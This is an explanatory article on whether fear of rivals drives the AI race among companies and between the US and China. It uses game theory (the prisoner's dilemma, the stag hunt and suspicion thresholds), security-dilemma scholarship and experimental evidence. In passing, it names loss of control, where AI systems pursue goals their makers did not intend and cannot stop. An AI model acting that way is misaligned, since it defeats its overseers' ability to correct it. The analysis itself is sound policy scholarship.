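# Fear of Losing as a Driver of the AI Race: Worst-Case Planning When Rivals Cannot See Each Other

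## The claim that AI developers race out of fear

The AI race is the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. A handful of companies are competing with each other, and the United States is competing with China. The usual explanation is the money and power the winner would gain. Another explanation is that the competitors would gladly slow down, but they hurry because each fears what a rival could do with a stronger system and none can check how far the others have come. Political scientists developed this kind of reasoning for arms races between states, and it draws partly on the military habit of preparing for the worst an enemy might do.

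### The two races

The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among about five companies and one between the two superpowers. He allows that the number of companies could be as low as two or as high as a dozen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing in a way that fits both. An actor races when its decisions about advanced AI aim mainly to speed up its own work and get there before others. Such an actor avoids any rule that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors.

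Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day, and the companies that make them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains that size matters so much to these companies because the best known method is to train large neural networks with a great deal of computing power and data, rather than to write human knowledge into the program by hand. Computing power comes from specialized chips, and the best of these are American designs. This gives the US government leverage through export controls, which require companies to get its permission before selling certain goods abroad.

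If the racers are right, the race leads to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable still, perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of fieldmice. American officials now use the word much more loosely. In a November 2026 press release, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) used "super intelligence (SI) chips" to mean the chips that run today's AI.

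Building AI in a hurry may also lead to loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and the makers cannot stop them. Rendall and colleagues think a race makes this more likely, because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. Each racer therefore has reason to fear both its rival and the AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a reason why fear of the rival tends to be stronger: defeat by an opponent looks immediate, while the danger from the AI is in the future.

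Countries racing to build AI can't simply agree to slow down, because no government stands above them to enforce the agreement. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. Two companies that distrust each other can sign a contract and go to court over it, or ask a legislature to bind them both, but Washington and Beijing have no such court. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he wished that American companies had more time. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to the news story *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*.

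In principle, the US government could act as a referee among the American companies, but Ferguson wrote in June 2026 that it had made a conscious decision not to regulate AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that some agreements among companies to limit their speed would be legally difficult without the government's support. The two races also reinforce each other, since a company that cannot slow down because of China can use that as an excuse to keep racing its domestic rivals.

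### Five premises

The argument that fear drives the race needs five premises.

1. Each racer would rather not race if it were sure that the others would not.
2. What one side does to make itself safer looks threatening to the other.
3. Neither side can see what the other has or what it intends.
4. Each side therefore plans for the worst plausible rival instead of the most probable one.
5. Each side thinks that defeat would be irreversible.

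Suppose a head of government would stop if the other side stopped, but cannot tell whether it has. She might well accept a one-in-ten chance that the other side was secretly pressing ahead if a late start would cost her country only a year's profits, but not if her country would never recover. Because she plans for the worst plausible case, she may not even ask whether the chance is one in ten or one in fifty, and she speeds up. Her counterpart, who was just as reluctant and also wanted only to be safe, sees the new data centers and chip bans but not the reluctance behind them, and speeds up too. Each now has evidence that the suspicion was right.

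Calling the motive "fear" depends on the first premise, that the racers would stop if each could be sure the others would. This premise is also the hardest to check, because a racer who meant to win in any case would say the same thing. Amodei's conduct partly fits it. In September 2026 he called on the whole industry to slow down. His company immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators, but he left limits on speed to agreements with other companies and governments. A year earlier, Brundage had noted a similar condition in written safety policies, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Such a clause doesn't show that a company is frightened, because a greedy company that wanted a way out of its safeguards would write it too.

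Many descriptions of the race drop this premise without remark. The trade expert Alex Capri, whom a reporter quotes in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, from September 2026, calls the race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so even a perfectly reliable promise of restraint from the rival would only be an invitation to race alone and win. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has the same assumption in a formula. Each of two economies, *i* and *j*, tries to maximize

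U_i = m_i − ψ·m_j

where *m* is the capability of an economy's AI and ψ, a number greater than zero, measures how much *i* minds the capability of *j*. Raising m_i raises U_i no matter what *j* does. An economy with these preferences would race against a rival that it knew to be standing still. Yet the motive Capri gives is that each country speeds up "to avoid falling victim to the other", and that motive would vanish if each could be sure of the other. He has taken the name from one game and the psychology from another. Game theorists keep the two apart by calling the gain from racing alone greed and the loss that a racer avoids by not being left behind fear.

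The second premise is the security dilemma, in which a state that tries to make itself more secure can unintentionally make others feel less secure. Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who wrote the opening argument in Kreps and colleagues, takes the idea from Robert Jervis. Amodei's September essay is a small example. He wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies, so that they have "breathing room" to slow down and work on safety. In Beijing, this reads as a plan to keep China behind, and the Foreign Ministry replied, as CBS News reported, that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI.

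On the third premise, Kreps compares AI with nuclear weapons. Outsiders can count missiles because they are large, but they have trouble assessing progress in AI, which sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. They can still learn a good deal, because companies sell access to many of their models and anyone can test those. The tests give a fairly steady picture of who is ahead, but they don't cover a model that a company has kept to itself or show what a government plans to do with it.

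Worst-case planning arises from that remaining uncertainty. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China the United States would need to feel safe slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. For a year, tests had shown Chinese models to be months behind, but people still worried that the tests might miss something or that China was about to benefit from a hidden advantage. This looks like an example of the fourth premise, but Qian thinks that anxiety about losing leads people to pick out the evidence that confirms it. Someone who deliberately plans for the worst and someone too anxious to accept good news may choose the same policy, but better information would probably change only the planner's mind.

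The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which is usually stated in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could lastingly dominate all rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without such an advantage, the losers could catch up in time and would together be too strong for the winner to dominate, so defeat would lose "much of its anticipated horror". They doubt that AGI would bring complete domination. Whether they are right hardly matters for explaining the race, though, because a false belief among presidents and chief executives that second place is fatal will produce the same hurry as a true one.

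The five premises also don't require the rival to be racing, since the possibility that it is would be enough to cause fear. This matters because several researchers doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that Beijing is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to it. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, the government's priorities and limits on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete along other lines. Rendall and colleagues add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it is.

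### Other reasons to hurry

The main alternative explanations do not rely on worst-case planning. The simplest is profit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the commentator Karpf (2026) describes a few barely regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money. Another is ambition. Ferguson emphasizes the egos of the company chiefs and Xi Jinping's wish to eclipse Mao. Domestic politics may matter more than either, because an industry can use the logic of "win the race or lose everything", which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sets out to refute, against any rule it dislikes. Finally, the rival may really be hostile, in which case those who hurry have judged the danger correctly and reassurance should not stop them.

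Hostility is a difficult case because it also produces fear. The five premises describe two sides that could live with each other but fail to find this out. If one side would use a decisive lead to dominate the other, the other side's fear is still real, but it does not come from mutual ignorance, and better information about each other would make the race faster.

The claim that developers race out of fear and "not from greed alone" allows that greed plays a part. At least some developers do hurry for money, and Amodei warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" in the same essay in which he worries about authoritarian powers. Such evidence would refute a claim that greed plays no part, but it doesn't refute this one. To do that, someone would have to show that the race would run just as fast if every developer knew that the others were holding back. A claim so hard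 to refute is of little use until one asks how much the race would slow if the fear went away. The motives can also reinforce each other, because a single developer who would race alone for profit is enough to make the fears of more cautious developers correct.

### Where the race stands at the end of 2026

American companies lead Chinese ones by months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scores 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites a September estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include many of the Chinese ones, were three to six months behind, and suggests that the Chinese gap could grow to nine. Among the Americans, the blogger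 Alberto judged in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled away from the rest, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Washington both loosened and tightened its chip controls in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China to case-by-case review, as it announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). On November 15 it announced a rule to limit Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Rented computing had made up nearly a quarter of China's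 supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Beijing, meanwhile, has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push its companies toward domestic chips, and the president of Tencent has told analysts that training of the company's own models will slow.

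## Fear and greed as two reasons to race

Game theorists measure greed and fear by what a player gets in each possible outcome of a game. In the simplest version, two players choose once, at the same time, whether to race or to hold back. A player can end up in four situations, and the payoff for each has a traditional letter:

- T, the temptation: the player races and the other holds back.
- R, the reward: both hold back.
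- P, the punishment: both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: the player holds back and the other races.

Greed is the gain from racing when the rival does not, T − R. Fear is the loss avoided by racing when the rival races, P − S. Both are differences between payoffs, not feelings, so P − S can be very large even for a calm president.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | −2 |
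| R | 3 | 0 |
| P | 1 | −10 |
| S | 0 | −50 |
| Greed (T − R) | 2 | −2 |
| Fear (P − S) | 1 | 40 |

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear are both positive. With the payoffs in the table, a player who expects the rival to hold back gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, though each would have had 3 if both had held back.

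The stag hunt is named after a story of Rousseau's, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to states. A group of hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that someone else is about to.

In a stag hunt, greed is zero or negative, and only fear can start a race. The payoffs in the table could describe two governments. If both hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. A government that races alone loses 2, because hurrying is expensive and risks an accident, and nobody was threatening it. If both race, each loses 10, and a government that holds back while the other races loses 50. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because a government that switched alone would do worse.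 It would lose 2 instead of 0 by starting to race, and 50 instead of 10 by stopping.

Which of the two happens depends on how much each side suspects the other. Let *q* be the probability that the rival is racing. Racing then pays (1 − q)T + qP on average, and holding back pays (1 − q)R + qS. Racing is the better choice when

q(P − S) > (1 − q)(R − T)

and therefore when *q* is greater than

(R − T) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

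This is the suspicion threshold. A player who would rather not race will race if they put the probability that the other side is racing above it. In the example the threshold is 2/(2 + 40), or about 5 percent, so a head of government who is 94 percent sure that the other side has stopped should still race.

The threshold is so low because, in this example, the loss from holding back while the rival races (P − S) is twenty times the loss from racing while the rival holds back (R − T). If R − T were 10 instead of 2, the threshold would be 10/50, or 20 percent. A government that takes loss of control seriously has a larger R − T, so it can tolerate more doubt about its rival before it races. But worrying about the AI does not reduce its fear of the rival. Once the rival is racing, the danger of an uncontrolled system exists whether or not the government joins in, so that danger lowers P and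 S by roughly the same amount and P − S stays about the same.

The formula treats *q* as fixed, but in a real rivalry each side's suspicion depends partly on what it thinks the other side suspects, which is how a security dilemma starts.

When greed and fear are both positive, racing is better on average than holding back for every value of *q*, so there is no threshold to calculate. The average advantage of racing is (1 − q)(T − R) + q(P − S), which is positive because both differences are. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the table, it comes to 2 − q. A player gains 1 by racing if certain that the rival is racing and 2 if certain that the rival is holding back, so more trust makes racing more attractive. To stop such a player, someone has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty for racing larger than 2.

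### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tried to measure which motive matters more by paying people to play these games. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) used four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, keeping R and P fixed and giving T and S either a high or a low value, so that greed and fear varied separately. According to a later review of the experiment in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024), both motives helped to predict how often people cooperated, and greed had the larger effect. People were also more likely to cooperate if they had earlier settled on the best outcome in a coordination game, where trust is the only obstacle, especially if they had played those earlier rounds with the same partner throughout.

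A later experiment found the opposite ranking. In Mantilla's *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas* (2012), 204 students in Bogotá each played thirty rounds. In the baseline game, greed and fear were both worth 100 Colombian pesos. One variant cut the sucker's payoff from 500 pesos to 100, which raised fear to 500, and another raised the temptation payoff instead. The extra fear reduced cooperation considerably more than the extra greed did.

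Two larger analyses also disagree. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Risk, defined as fear divided by P, best explained the differences among games that people played only once, while temptation, defined as greed divided by T, best explained those among games repeated a fixed number of times. Mengel concluded that policies that make cooperation less risky are more promising than policies that make betrayal less tempting. If that carried over to AI, governments would do better to protect a developer that slows down than to tax the gains of one that doesn't.

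Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed the 73 one-shot games in her data and found that only 36 were prisoner's dilemmas in the strict sense, with mutual cooperation giving the largest total payoff. In those 36, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect on cooperation. They then designed eight games that varied one motive at a time, keeping R at 500 points. Raising T from 600 to 800 in one pair of games cut cooperation from 49 to 36 percent among students at Nottingham and from 59 to 47 percent among online workers. Lowering S from 90 to 20, which makes cooperation riskier, hardly changed it, from 49 to 45 percent among the students and from 59 to 60 percent among the workers. These people had played all eight games and could compare them. When 1,609 other online workers each played just one game, neither motive had a significant effect. Only the gap between R and P did, and people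 cooperated more when they had more to gain from mutual cooperation.

So the prisoner's dilemma experiments do not show that either motive is generally stronger. A deeper problem is that greed and fear are both reasons to defect, so a player who defects could be acting on either.

The pre-emptive strike game avoids this problem by removing greed. Each player can pay a small amount to make the other lose a larger one, but nobody profits from attacking, so T is lower than R. At most, a strike protects the attacker's remaining money, and Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, points out that doing nothing is clearly the better choice. Even so, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, found that the mere possibility of an attack led a significant proportion of participants to strike first.

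*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports an experiment with 176 participants that tested whether people attack out of fear or out of spite, meaning they enjoy making the other player lose money. Fear led people to attack, but spite did not. It made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the participant's own group or to another.

Strangers playing for small sums are in a very different situation from people running a national AI program. Still, the strike game is the best evidence here that fear alone is enough to make people attack, because its players attacked people who had no reason to attack them. Fear and greed may both be stronger in companies and governments than in individual players. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier findings that belonging to a group brings out greed and that facing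 a group brings out fear.

### Security seekers and greedy states

Scholars of international relations divide states in much the same way. A security seeker wants only to be safe, while a greedy state would expand even if it were safe. The political scientist Charles Glaser chose the word "greedy" because the usual words, "expansionist" and "aggressive", can describe both a state that wants territory for its own sake and one that wants it for protection.

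Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, adds that greed and insecurity are separate scales. A state can be greedy and secure, like the adversary in most arguments for deterrence, or insecure without being greedy, like the two sides of a security dilemma. He thinks that Jervis's models overlooked states that are both greedy and insecure. An AI company with investors to please and a rival close behind is probably both, so proof of greed in a racer doesn't rule out fear.

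In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser connects this to the two games. Two security seekers facing each other have the preferences of a stag hunt. But a security seeker facing a greedy state has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, because expansion helps keep it safe. It wants to get ahead even if the other side is holding back now, because it can't rely on that to continue. Some of his game-theorist colleagues object that a player's payoffs should not change with the opponent, and he grants that a proper treatment would need a game with several periods. Even so, a government that would gladly stop if it faced a government like itself may refuse to stop if it believes its rival is greedy.

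Greedy states seriously challenge any theory that explains competition by mutual fear. Randall Schweller, another political scientist, holds that where a greedy state exists, there is a threat but no security dilemma. Glaser doesn't go that far, but he accepts that unilateral concessions are always a mistake against a state that is greedy and secure. Restraint might still work against a greedy state that is also insecure, because it could reduce that state's fear by more than it adds to its opportunity. Glaser's *Fear factor* (2024) applies the distinction to China and Russia. The standard advice is to deter them and keep the military advantage if they are greedy, but if they are insecure the answer "is not so simple".

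### Which game is the AI race?

Two recent models of the AI race have titles that seem to contradict each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written at RAND, an American policy research organization, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. It assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI. The winner gets *A*, and the loser gets a smaller amount *B*, which is still positive because the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

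Subtracting the payoffs from each other gives a simple result:

fear = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

greed = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Fear is always positive, and greed is fear minus the shared danger, *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when fear, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than *c*, and otherwise it is a coordination game like the stag hunt. Suppose that winning is worth 100, losing is worth 40, and a slower country still wins a quarter of the time. Fear is then 15. If the shared danger is 10, greed is 5 and both countries accelerate whatever they believe about each other. If it is 20, greed is −5 and each country accelerates only if it thinks the other is more than 25 percent likely to do so.

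The title therefore names only one of the two results that Abraham and colleagues derive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, is just as one-sided in its title, because *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also contains both games. Here the choice is between building superintelligence and not building it at all. If neither side builds, nothing happens, and the payoff is 0. The winner gets *W* and the loser loses the same amount. With probability *p* the winner loses control of its system, and everyone suffers a harm that can be written as *H*. Greed is then (1 − p)W − pH, and it is negative when *p* is greater than

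W / (W + H)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below 10 percent and a stag hunt when it is above.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that an agreement could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%", because a country that held back while its rival secretly succeeded would be finished. By the formula above, a crossover of 50 percent or more would require winning to be at least as good as doom is bad. The essay also points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates the game may well be a stag hunt. That depends on the ratio of *H* to *W*, and people can reasonably disagree about that ratio. A commenter on the essay notes that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live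 more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make *W* very large for a leader who thinks that way.

Even in a stag hunt the race can be hard to stop. With the essay's payoffs, the suspicion threshold is 1 − (1 − p)W/(pH). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is about 19 percent when the chance of doom is 12 percent, and about 56 percent when it is 20 percent. Just past the crossover, a modest suspicion is therefore enough to restart the race. Ash's worry about defeat makes fear larger and so lowers the threshold, but it does not turn the essay's stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the loser's payoff does not appear in T or R.

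The two models differ most in what happens when both sides hold back. In the essay, nobody builds superintelligence and nobody loses. In the RAND model, AGI still arrives, a little more safely, and one of the two countries still comes second. Fear of coming second is therefore part of the reason to accelerate even against a rival that keeps to the baseline. In the version above where the danger is set at 20, the game is a coordination game. If losing becomes worse, so that the loser gets 4 instead of 40, greed rises from −5 to 4 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff that theorists call greed has risen only because both countries are more afraid of losing, not because either has become more ambitious.

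If rivals agree to build carefully, they are still competing, and each still has a reason to cheat unless the danger of cheating is large. An agreement not to build, if both sides could check it, would remove that reason for a side that mainly fears losing. It would do less to reduce the incentive for a side that mainly wants to win.

The RAND model also has a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each round brings some profit from ordinary AI. Restraint can then hold even if the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, as long as steady development earns more per round than rushing ahead alone. How much more depends on how near AGI seems. In the example with greed of 5, steady development has to earn about 0.6 more per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, and over 5 more if the chance is 50 percent. Countries that believe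 AGI is imminent are therefore the hardest to restrain. Threats of retaliation can help, but as Abraham and colleagues note, a country can punish only cheating it can detect.

Both models assume that the players know each other's payoffs, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. This limitation is large when explaining a race between rivals who cannot see each other, because a country that knew its rival was in a stag hunt would already know most of what it wants to know.

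### When a rival verifiably stops

Fear and greed would lead to different choices if one side stopped and could prove it. Suppose a rival halts its largest training runs and lets inspectors see enough to rule out a hidden program, so that *q* drops almost to zero. A racer with the stag hunt payoffs from the table does better by 2 if it stops as well. A racer with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs has more reason to race than before, since racing now gains it 2 instead of 1.

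A lasting slowdown in reply would be strong evidence of fear, because a greedy racer would be giving up the prize just when it had become easiest to take. Carrying on would be weaker evidence of greed, because a fearful racer might do the same. It might doubt the inspectors, and with a threshold of 5 percent, a little doubt would be enough. It might also think that the rival could start again in a month, or it might have other rivals. If a company has four competitors and gives each an independent 2 percent chance of secretly racing, the chance that at least one is racing is almost 8 percent, which is above the threshold.

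No leading developer or government has yet stopped in this way, so nobody has run the test. But a racer's motive should also show in how it treats inspections. A fearful racer would pay for good inspections and submit to them, because proof that the others had stopped would spare it from having to race. A greedy racer is better off if inspections stay impossible, since its rivals' secrecy gives it an excuse to go on.

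## The security dilemma: how defensive steps provoke one another

In a stag hunt, a player races only if it thinks the other side is likely enough to race, so a theory of fear has to explain where that suspicion comes from. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which suspicion can grow even though neither side has done anything it considers aggressive.

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live next to each other with no higher authority over them. Each fears that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Since none ever feels entirely safe, they never stop gathering power. Herz had the atom bomb and the two superpowers in mind, but he thought people had faced the same problem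 since the beginning of history.

The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view while thinking about how historians explain wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, an essay included in a 1951 book, he argued that two states that both want peace can end up at war through misunderstanding, and that a historian who looks only for the wicked side will miss this. Each side feels its own fear but not the other's. Because it knows it means no harm, it can't see why the other should be nervous. The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* objected that Butterfield carried Christian charity "almost to excess", because the power of bad men is never negligible.

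Both accounts make the dilemma sound permanent. Jervis asked why, if so, we are not all dead, and looked for the circumstances that make the dilemma severe or mild.

### The spiral

Suppose that two countries both want only to be safe.

1. The first builds something for its own protection that would also help in an attack.
2. The second can see what the first has built, but not why.
3. The second can't afford to assume the best, so it builds too.
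4. The first knows that it threatened nobody. It concludes that the second must want something other than safety, and it builds more.

The fourth step does the most damage, because one side takes the other's frightened reply as evidence of bad intentions. Jervis gives a clear example from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a nation that was not planning aggression had any reason to fear the treaty. Acheson said it had none, and that any nation that complained should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, any Soviet objection to the treaty would be a sign of guilt.

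A state can easily underrate how much its own defenses threaten a rival. Before the First World War the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a German fleet stronger than Britain's would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The Germans did mean their navy to be used against Britain, but they also knew that in any quarrel the British navy could seize their colonies and stop their trade, whether or not Britain wanted that power.

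Planners can also make the spiral look inevitable by leaving out options. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway toward the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommended building. As Jervis points out, the memorandum never mentioned that neither might build.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that describing AI as a race somebody must win is partly self-fulfilling, because people use the idea to justify the behavior that makes everyone insecure.

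### Offense, defense and the four worlds

Jervis thought the strength of the dilemma depends mainly on whether attack is easier than defense and whether anyone can tell the two apart.

Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This balance affects how many arms a country must buy to feel safe again after a rival arms itself. Suppose one side buys 100 units of arms. If defense has the advantage, its rival might need only 50 to feel as safe as before. The first side can answer that with 25, and the race dies out after the two have bought about 200 units in total. If offense has the advantage and the rival needs 150, the next reply is 225, and the purchases keep growing.

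The balance between offense and defense also decides whether it helps to strike first in a crisis. In 1914 the continental powers thought it did, because Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded them that an attack could win decisively with few losses. They therefore recruited allies in advance, spent heavily and hurried to mobilize. But once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. War might still have come, but nobody would have needed to start it early. Governments' beliefs about the balance can therefore matter more than the balance itself.

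If other states can recognize a weapon as defensive, a state can use it to make itself safer without frightening anyone. A line of forts, for example, can't cross a border. Most weapons are harder to classify, and the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended only on which end of it you were looking at. Defenses can also support an attack. Hitler built forts to hold off France while he turned east, and in 1973 Egypt's air defenses made its attack on Israel possible. The British foreign secretary Sir John Simon replied to the skeptics of his day that some weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if the line between the two is blurred.

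Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody can tell offense from defense** | First world: doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | Second world: the dilemma exists, but peaceful states can probably all be secure. Most of history looks like this. |
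| **Offense and defense look different** | Third world: no dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get a warning when a rival buys offensive arms. | Fourth world: doubly stable. Aggressors reveal themselves and would probably fail. |

Jervis thought that the fourth world would have existed in the decade before 1914 if leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

### Where AI belongs

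AI belongs in the top row. The same general-purpose model can find flaws in a power company's software for engineers who want to fix them or for attackers who want to cut the power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar example and warns that building AI to defend against AI threats may also speed up attack.

A country's AI purchases also reveal little about its intentions. Jervis noted that states worry more about a neighbor's railway if it has no commercial value, because then only a military purpose can explain it. Nearly everything in AI has commercial value, so a government planning to use AI for conquest could justify every data center on commercial grounds, and a government with no such plans could not prove it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, because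 AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, though it could include an arms race in military AI. Most of what a rival does with AI is therefore harmless, but no country can give up the dangerous part without giving up much of the useful part.

It is harder to settle whether AI favors offense or defense. The case for offense is strongest in cybersecurity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders must protect everything, that AI could carry out attacks in minutes instead of weeks, and that many organizations already struggle with basic security. Biology may be similar, since the safety report cites a study suggesting that attackers have the advantage now and that AI may increase it.

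Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite also worry that advanced AI might undermine nuclear deterrence by finding a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or by making an impenetrable missile defense. In Jervis's analysis, even a missile shield counts as offensive, because a country that could protect its cities could attack without fearing retaliation.

There is also a good case that defense will gain. A software company can run the best tools on its own code before anyone else sees it, and once its engineers fix a flaw, no attacker can use it. In Ukraine, cheap drones and dense sensors have led to very heavy losses in massed armored assaults. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) takes this as a sign that the balance may tilt toward defense, though it calls the direction "genuinely unsettled". The threat of nuclear retaliation works much like a strong defense, because an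 attacker can't win even if all its missiles get through. The political scientist James Fearon argues, according to Rendall and colleagues, that countermeasures could preserve this effect even against a superintelligence.

An advantage for defense might not last. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a cyber arms race and measures the balance as the attacker's gain from a little more AI divided by the defender's gain from a little more. Defense is ahead when this ratio is below 1. In the model, the ratio rises as the defender invests more, partly because the attacker's AI wears down the defenses that the defender has come to rely on.

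So AI is probably in different worlds for different purposes. It looks closer to the first in cyber security, but still looks like the second for the survival of nuclear-armed states. Governments act on what they believe, though, as they did in 1914. A president who wrongly thought a rival's AI was about to make a first strike possible would act as if the first world already existed.

### How a small doubt spreads

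The spiral described so far takes time because each side waits to see what the other has built. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that suspicion can have the same effect before anyone has built anything. In their game, two players decide once, at the same time, whether to arm. Almost every type of player would prefer that neither arm, but a few types would arm whatever the other did. Each player knows its own type but not the other's.

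Suppose that 1 percent of players always race. The other 99 percent would rather not, and their suspicion thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent. The 1 percent is enough to alarm anyone whose threshold is below 1 percent, which is a twentieth of the others. They race as well, and the expected share of racers rises to about 6 percent. But every player can work this out, so those with thresholds below 6 percent now race too, and the share reaches about 30 percent. No threshold is as high as that, so everyone races. As a formula, for as long as the current share is below 20 percent:

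next share = 0.01 + 0.99 × (current share / 0.20)

All of this happens in the players' reasoning, and 99 percent of them would have held back if they had been sure the other player would too.

The example assumes that the players' thresholds are independent, and that each player knows how thresholds are distributed but has no information about this particular rival. It also assumes that they choose only once, can't talk first, follow the reasoning to the end, and trust each other to do so. AI developers, by contrast, choose again every month and have watched each other for years. The example therefore shows that a race can start even when almost everyone is reluctant, but it can't show how likely a race is.

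The spread of the thresholds matters most. Suspicion keeps growing only if, at every level, the share of players it would move to race is larger than the level itself. If the thresholds ran from 10 to 30 percent instead, the 1 percent would not push anyone else to race, and the race could stop with them. Everyone could still end up racing if everyone expected it. The distrust also has to be mutual. If one player's threshold were publicly known to be well above 1 percent, that player could safely hold back, and the other could rely on it.

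Talking helps more than one might expect, considering that everyone has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström let the players announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before they choose, and found an equilibrium in which the announcements carry information. With their payoffs, the example would divide as follows:

- About 71 percent of players, with thresholds above roughly 5.6 percent, say Dove and mean it.
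- About 3 percent, who always race or very nearly always do, also say Dove, because they want the other side unarmed.
- The 26 percent in between say Hawk, because what they want most is to know what is coming.

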